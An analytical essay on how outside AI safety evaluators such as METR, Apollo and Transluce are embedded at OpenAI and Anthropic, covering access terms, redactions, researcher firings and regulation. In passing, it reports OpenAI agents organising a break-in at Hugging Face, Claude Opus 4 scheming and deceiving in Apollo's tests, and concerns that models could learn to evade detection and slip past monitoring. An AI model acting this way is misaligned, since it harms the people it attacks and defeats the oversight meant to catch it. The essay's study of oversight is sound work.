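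By May 2026, METR (2026) had released both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what METR had objected to before Anthropic proposed revisions. For a separate METR report that month on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

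METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026 under less generous terms. It received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. In return, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this approval was only a check for confidential information. It reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Such an understanding may well hold while relations are good, but a reviewer most needs a formal right to publish when it has found something the developer badly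 wants to hide.

METR also pointed out that if later models misbehaved less, this kind of testing could not show whether training had worked or the models had learned to avoid detection. METR thought that telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had first tried that kind of access in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The break-in at Hugging Face led to a second attempt. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August.

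METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set seven questions and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gave the whole period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The team could explain in detail how the agents had organised the attack but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

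Six days was also very little time for so much material. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR called often unreliable. These reading agents used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators could not question the internal model most involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

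OpenAI did respond to complaints about access. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators noted that theirs was incomplete. A company that wanted only a quick endorsement would probably not have done this.

The team quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, citing its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed at the start that the team could describe the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

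OpenAI's comments affected the wording more than they had in June. This time METR edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response, as well as making corrections. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer, but readers have only the final version and cannot tell which ones did.

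### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators moved in and can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

Three weeks later METR published its first results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the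 omitted items hard to describe without revealing them.

METR's access still let it tell the public something that Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

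METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. A tame reviewer would probably not have published either criticism. But Brinsa is right to complain that the public got METR's conclusions without the evidence. Other researchers can't check METR's reasoning, so for now they have to rely largely on its reputation.

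Amodei had promised in September that Anthropic would redact only security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and never a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR describes broader terms for its assessment, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That would include an internal survey in which engineers complained about rushed safety tests, even though the survey would not help a rival build anything. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions fits Amodei's promise, and the unfavourable findings appeared, but the promise protects METR's conclusions better than the evidence for them.

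Anthropic has disclosed much less about its other evaluators. In its October announcement, it named Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, but gave no comparable terms for either. When it announced the Accenture partnership in September, Anthropic wrote that many details of embedded evaluation were still to be worked out and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

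### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often grant such a delay because publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. But a delay without a firm end date could also keep an embarrassing finding quiet until after a release or a share sale.

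OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the pilots that the company announced on 16 November, including procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Goodfire's work, mostly advice to OpenAI's own researchers, is the least like an outside review. The other three organisations have narrower subjects than a general safety inspection would:

- Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice.
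- Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access. METR had less freedom in August, when OpenAI wrote the questions. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

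Apollo and Transluce have published enough about their terms to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
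| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the reviewer may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm information from staff | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

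According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. This further restriction is significant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the public would not learn the details from its report.

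The full findings of the Transluce pilot will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but works in confidence. The pilot could therefore restrain the company without the public knowing.

Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which are sensible grounds. But the person a company most wants to keep out may be the one who knows where to look for problems, so it would help if Transluce could report any rejection.

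### What employees may tell an assessor

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo's team that her group skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

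OpenAI has some good reasons for this rule. The engineer could be mistaken or might have a grudge against her manager, and an official report would give lunchtime gossip more weight than it deserves. Journalists also normally require a second source, but they don't usually need the company's permission to use what a source has told them.

The rule may also discourage employees from talking. To request confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and the company might be able to work out who said it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on a list of approved contacts approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

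Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She thinks conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". The summer's events support her view, since OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings before the hacking began. An assessor would be unlikely to discover that kind of problem from transcripts of AI agents alone, but might quickly learn of it by talking freely to the people who gave the warnings.

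OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Both would help if OpenAI usually agrees to these requests. The number it refuses would be a better guide than the rules to how open the pilots are.

### The right to say that something is missing

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for a reviewer's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. How useful this right is depends on what the reviewer can say about a redaction.

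In the earlier example, developers suppressed half of Reviewer A's 200 objections at random, and 13.3% of the 900 models that A seemed to have approved were flawed. Now suppose that A is allowed to announce that a developer has removed something important. Readers then regain everything they had lost, because they can tell the 100 models with suppressed objections, of which 80% are flawed, from the 800 that A really approved, of which 5% are flawed.

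It works less well if developers also remove trade secrets from favourable reports. Suppose they do this in half of the 800 cases in which A approved the model, and A can say only that important material is missing. The same notice then appears on 500 reports. Of those 500 models, 100 (20%) are flawed, the same share readers would have expected without a review.

A reviewer should be able to describe what kind of evidence is missing and, ideally, whether that evidence made the developer look better or worse. METR's table of redacted evidence partly does this. Its notices about missing information are also informative because they differ between reports, and readers would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared in every one. In its May report on four developers, METR stated that no important information was missing except where noted, and it used nearly the same words in August. In November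 it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

Some of what reviewers see should stay secret. Anthropic argues that publishing all safety-relevant information could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive facts about its computing power and training methods. It therefore lets evaluators examine the material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. If this works as intended, the public learns much more than it would from the company alone, without rivals learning how to copy the company's work.

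For METR's November report, this argument is about safety as well as profit. Evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors speed up theirs, and so intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow. METR accepts the general point, and in its June note called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of valuable technical details. METR's own confidentiality policy has six levels, the strictest of which keeps some material from most of its staff (METR (2026)).

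Confidentiality can also get reviewers better access. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that expected reviewers to publish everything would show them less, and might not let them in at all, which could leave them with very little to publish. Charnock and colleagues list fear of legal trouble and bad publicity among the obstacles to embedded assessment.

None of this requires the developer to have the last word on what counts as confidential. At OpenAI, disagreements with Transluce over access or redactions go first to a company contact and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so no outsider settles these disputes. Courts handle a similar problem by letting a judge read disputed documents in private. An arbitrator who could do the same could protect real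 secrets and stop a company from using confidentiality to hide information that is only embarrassing.

### How the pilots compare with the pledges

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Apollo says its access is governed by "scoped rules".

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is walking back Altman's promise. The company presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the promise. He finds this claim plausible, and the accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, not for access like an employee's. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. But he welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and chose credible organisations.

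OpenAI's defence is that embedded assessment is new. Its spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards for it yet and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's agreement partly supports this defence, since both sides intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment has much the same limits, it will be harder to attribute them to the practice being new.

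Anthropic has come closer to what its chief executive promised. METR has broad access there, and its published disagreements suggest that it can use that access. Anthropic's main shortfall so far is that not enough of the evidence reaches the public, while OpenAI's begins earlier, with limits on what assessors may see.

### Proposed standards

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September sets five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. The first, independence, includes the rules on money and other business that Accenture does not fully meet. It also requires evaluators to keep full editorial control. The other four are:

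- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say.
- Companies should not retaliate against them, in court or by threatening their funding, for unflattering conclusions.
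- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, since it has brought in four organisations at once. But the list of approved contacts is hard to reconcile with candid conversations. Both companies have broader redaction rights than the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. The letter would permit redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time.

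The time limit could resolve part of the dispute over METR's November report. A method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and METR could then publish the evidence without helping anybody catch up. Outsiders could check whether it had supported METR's conclusions. This would be too late to affect decisions about the models in question, but a reviewer who expects others to see the evidence eventually has good reason to be careful.

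The letter gives AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the circumstances of its work at OpenAI, and the Forum says other early adopters include METR and SecureBio. If many evaluators describe their terms in the same way, readers can compare them more easily. Such a standard has no force if a developer refuses to meet it, and the letter calls for more enforcement.

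Charnock and colleagues go into more practical detail, discussing seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, how much they publish, and where they can take unresolved concerns. Two of the paper's eight contributors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the Forum's letter, and the two documents unsurprisingly agree on a lot.

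The paper proposes reversing the usual burden of proof on access. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more material and the company decides whether to provide it. Under the proposal, evaluators would get any additional information they requested unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would have to tell them the reason. Developers could still refuse unreasonably, but those refusals would be easier to describe in a report.

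Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer that chooses when to invite reviewers can pick a quiet month. Unannounced visits, like the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat, are one way to prevent this. A team that is always present has less need for surprise visits, and it can check whether the company carried out last quarter's recommendations.

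The authors expect all this to take time and accept that evaluators working in an office may come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising the visitors, keeping them away from unrelated operations, restricting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before they can work elsewhere. Some of these precautions would make a reviewer's job harder. An escort who protects trade secrets may also overhear an employee's complaint, so evaluators would still need somewhere to talk to staff alone.

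## What happens after an adverse finding

A developer can ignore a critic whose findings have no consequences for it. But if a finding would delay a release or embarrass the company just before a share sale, the developer has to decide how to respond, even if it decides to do nothing. The developer's response shows whether the reviewer has had any effect, while the reviewer's funding and contract show only what it might be able to do.

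There are four main responses, and each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Response | What the developer does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Changes the model or its own practices | It may have planned the change anyway |
| Public dispute | Argues that the finding is wrong | The finding may be wrong |
| Retaliation | Punishes the critic or the critic's sources | They may have broken a reasonable rule |
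| Neglect | Carries on as before | The fault may be trivial |

Retaliation is the easiest of these to misread. The Kremlin punished some candidates who won by accident, so punishment doesn't prove a critic meant to challenge anyone.

### Corrections at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

Anthropic made a comparable change in 2025, after Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal, and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, decided that it had largely fixed the problem, and released it that May. It also published Apollo's advice.

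Apollo depended on Anthropic for access and still gave about the harshest advice a tester can give. But Anthropic probably gave up little by acting on it. The company was still training the model and had noticed similar problems itself, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo. A correction is better evidence of a reviewer's influence when the developer has to give something up to make it, such as an announced launch date.

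Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has corrected a fault. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring of its agents. They propose that after every embedded assessment, the developer should publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports, and make one senior employee formally accountable for the response. Evaluators would list in their reports whatever the developer had not yet dealt with, which would make neglect much easier to see.

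### Arguing with a critic in public

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore a new California law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving without being instructed to. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

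Anyone could read the framework and form an opinion about this dispute. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over how much AI was speeding up the company's research is harder to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. In both cases, though, the developer thought the criticism worth answering.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the *New York Times*. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. They also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg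 Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Catching an attack in a replay is easier than catching it live because the engineers already know what to look for. Still, the result suggests that the two employees had pointed to a weakness the company could have fixed.

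According to the lawmakers, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. Such a pause probably costs far more than better monitoring would have in the spring.

The two employees were not outside reviewers, but a reviewer who reports only to a developer could get the same response. The public has little chance of seeing this kind of neglect, and people outside OpenAI might never have heard about the warnings if the agents had not attacked anyone.

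### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The inquiry that led to their dismissal reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to the article, Astra used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), Free Press Journal's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how the security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on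 the messaging app Signal. The team found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in alongside METR.

On 8 October the three safety researchers OpenAI fired published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied the next day. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) report most of what each side has said.

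| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Balesni believes it was because they put safety above the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, in a pattern of misconduct |
| Did they leak anything? | They deny being The Information's source and deny giving confidential information to outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures |
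| Was METR the reason? | Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR | It has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| What reason did Wang get? | She says OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email, and that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked | It has not given details |
| Was it about safety? | They fear the dismissals will make colleagues afraid to speak | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

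The most important facts are still disputed: what the researchers shared, who received it, and whether company rules allowed it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could be a real trade secret. But Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared. The disappearing messages may have made the dispute harder to settle, because deleted messages can't serve as evidence for either side.

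The timing doesn't show why OpenAI fired the three either. METR published its critical report on the break-in in late August, and The Information's article came out a few days later. OpenAI could have started asking questions in September because it was angry about METR's report or because it was looking for a leak. In the week of the firings, it also told more than 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. This makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide every incident, but it is little evidence of why it fired these particular people.

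OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. But OpenAI's rules still restrict informal conversations between employees and the new assessors, and employees have now seen METR's last technical contact dismissed. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him, employees may decide that it is safer to say little.

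The law probably would not protect them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a problem inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Nolan reports that Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. His view is reasonable, because a company could hardly keep a secret if any employee could send documents to an outside group of their choice. But it leaves employees unprotected when they talk to assessors the company has invited in. A narrower law could protect employees who answer these assessors' questions about safety, without protecting disclosures to every outside group.

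In their October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, why that was a reason to fire them, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The answers would help, particularly if they included the written rules and explained how the company had treated other employees who broke them.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

The Midas Project had been in a dispute with OpenAI before it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. In 2025 OpenAI sent it a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. That October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received such subpoenas.

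One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were eating dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was supporting a state bill on AI safety at the time.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. The company wanted to know who funded these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode and pointed out that it had criticised Musk's AI company too.

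OpenAI's explanation justifies some of its demands better than others. Musk was its competitor and its opponent in court, so questions about his money were reasonable. It is harder to see why the company needed an organisation's messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

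A subpoena can hurt a small organisation even if the sender has a good reason for it, because answering one takes lawyers and time. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group because of its dispute with OpenAI. The group kept criticising the company anyway.

These critics had no contract, fee or access that OpenAI could withdraw, so any pressure on them had to be fairly visible. A developer can punish a reviewer it has given access by not inviting the reviewer back, and outsiders may never know whether the reviewer's findings were the reason.

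### What Illinois and the European Union require

When a review is voluntary, the developer can choose how to respond to it. A law could require a review, let someone other than the developer choose the reviewer, and set a penalty for a bad result. The best-known AI rules are more likely to require a review than to let someone else choose the reviewer or to penalize a bad result.

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. Charnock and colleagues also quote a requirement to publish a framework describing, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its precautions.

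The developer hires the auditor, so the auditor still has a reason to want to be hired again. The factories in Gujarat were also legally required to have an audit, and most of those that exceeded pollution limits were still reported as compliant. A compliance audit also mainly shows whether a company followed the required procedures, so a company could pass with a dangerous model or fail because it kept poor records about a safe one. The audit is annual, but developers release several models a year, so many of its findings will arrive after the models are in use.

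The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring companies to test models. Companies that sign it promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The companies choose these evaluators themselves, and can skip the outside testing if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they start looking early and cannot find anyone qualified.

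Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

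An evaluator's adverse finding doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The Commission must first decide that the company broke the act, and a company that finds a serious fault and deals with it properly might not have broken it. But signatories have to report to the Commission's AI Office on their safety work, including what the outside evaluators found, so officials who can punish the developer may see a finding that the developer would rather ignore.

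### Who can stop a release

In September 1960 an American drug company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. The company complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

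The law required the company to satisfy Kelsey before it could sell thalidomide, so she could refuse without proving that the drug was dangerous. She did not know about the birth defects when she first refused.

No outside evaluator of frontier AI can halt a release. METR can publish its findings, within the limits of its agreements, and the UK AI Security Institute could not even require a second test of GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members are OpenAI directors. Among public authorities, the European Commission comes closest, because it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't choose the reviewer. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so it would usually have to act after the model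 was on sale.

Reviewers without such powers can take a serious concern to someone who has more. Charnock and colleagues list a senior safety employee, the board or another oversight body, and a government agency as options. They recommend going to the board first, and to the government in particularly serious cases that the company's own bodies have failed to resolve. But an evaluator who contacts the government may breach a confidentiality agreement unless the contract permits this in advance.

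Governments can also investigate what happened. In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Nolan reports. OpenAI cannot set the attorney general's questions as it did METR's. But such investigations are slow, and these two began after the harm was done.

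### Do powerless evaluators make companies look safer?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI think outside evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation is useful only if a law stops companies from building or releasing models found to be dangerous. Without such a law, a company can invite a respected nonprofit to test its model, ignore the findings, and still benefit from having invited it. They also argue that evaluators take up money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for the law.

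The campaigners also argue that companies should have to prove their work is safe, because leading AI researchers have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. In their view, evaluators reverse this burden of proof by letting development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They add that evaluators depend on the companies for access, share staff with them and call them partners, so the public may take the evaluators' silence for reassurance. The campaigners conclude that donors should stop funding evaluators and support campaigns instead, including their own.

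The campaigners' claim about missing laws is partly out of date. The European Commission can now order a dangerous model off the European market, so an evaluator's finding could have legal consequences there. The claim is mostly right elsewhere. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, but these mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

The main reply is that laws need evaluators who already exist. A legislator who wants to ban dangerous models has to define "dangerous" and find someone who can test for it, and both are easier if people have been doing such tests for years. The EU code supports this reply because it exempts a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If donors had stopped funding evaluators in 2023, more companies could have used that exemption.

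Defenders of evaluators also point to the history of the FDA. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans, Congress gave the agency the power to demand proof that drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, it added the power to demand proof that they worked. Disasters persuaded Congress to act, but it had an agency with experienced staff to give the new powers to. The campaigners could answer that those staff were civil servants, who didn't need a drug company's invitation to do their jobs. The need for experienced evaluators is a good reason to train them, but it doesn't show that they have to accept whatever terms developers offer in the meantime. They could practise on models that anyone can download, or work for governments.

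The complaint about the burden of proof seems aimed at the wrong people. Legislatures allow companies to release models without proving them safe, and would still allow it if METR closed. A system like the one Kelsey worked in would also need evaluators, to check the companies' proof. But evaluators can make the present arrangement seem more adequate than it is, particularly if a report's finding of no danger gets more attention than its limitations. METR tries to prevent this with its warnings to readers.

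Evaluators would destroy most of the value of their work if they publicised alarming results and kept quiet about reassuring ones. This policy has been suggested on the grounds that people who relax too early will regret it. But once readers knew about the policy, they would discount every alarm, and developers would have a good excuse for keeping evaluators out.

The campaigners report that people at evaluation organisations have told them privately that they would lose access to models if they spoke against the companies. These accounts are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them, but they fit METR's admission that its relationships with companies affected some of its choices. Evaluators do sometimes criticise the companies, however. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's conclusions, and Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy a model.

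It is harder to tell whether evaluators delay legislation, and the best evidence on each side comes from the same few months. When Donald Trump signed the White House accord, he argued that AI companies should police themselves. The companies' promise to hire outside auditors made that position easier to defend, as the campaigners had predicted. But Dario Amodei, whose company had just invited evaluators in, then proposed legislation that would make such reviews compulsory across the industry. The voluntary reviews will have been useful practice if Congress passes something like it, but otherwise the companies will still be able to cite their auditors when asked why there is no law.

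## Testing AI reviewers for independence

An AI developer has much less power over its critics than the Kremlin does. Courts can rule against it, rivals can overtake it, newspapers can print what its staff leak, and the state can change the law it works under. Its critics can also leave. Sergei Furgal is serving 22 years in prison, while an evaluator who falls out with OpenAI may lose a contract and some friends but can take a job at a university and go on criticising the company.

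In two respects, though, a developer has a stronger position than the Kremlin. It controls the evidence more tightly: Russians did not need an opposition party to tell them that the pension age was going up, whereas people outside a developer may never hear of a model that it uses only internally. It can also end a voluntary review whenever it likes and not invite the reviewer back, whereas the Kremlin usually had to find a criminal charge or a missing signature to get rid of a candidate.

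### Which political tests survive

One of the eight questions about parties has no equivalent for AI reviewers. A genuine opposition party tries to win office, but a reviewer such as METR isn't meant to run Anthropic. Winning an election gives a party the power to change things, so it makes more sense to ask whether reviewers have any power to make a developer act.

Asking who can shut a critic down is more useful for AI reviewers than for Russian parties. In Russia, the question could not distinguish Yabloko from the Communists, because the same officials could ban both. AI reviewers differ more in who can stop their work. For example, a developer can end METR's access but cannot remove a member of the UN panel.

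The best guide to a party's independence was how it voted on the issues the ruler cared about most. The equivalent for a reviewer is what it publishes when a finding could delay a release or cost the developer money. But reviewers leave much less evidence. Kuwait's assembly left a record of 2,693 final votes, while a reviewer may publish two or three reports a year with parts missing.

The subjects a reviewer avoids are also harder to notice in AI than in Russian politics, where everyone knew about the president and could see who avoided criticising him. Outsiders who don't know that an internal model exists can't notice that a report omits it, so this test works only if the reviewer publishes what it agreed to examine and what the developer excluded.

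Silence also has different innocent explanations in AI evaluation. A Russian politician who kept quiet about the war may have feared prison. An evaluator who keeps quiet about a model doesn't face that threat but may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Punishment was already a misleading sign of independence in Russia and is harder to see in AI evaluation, so corrections are a better guide.

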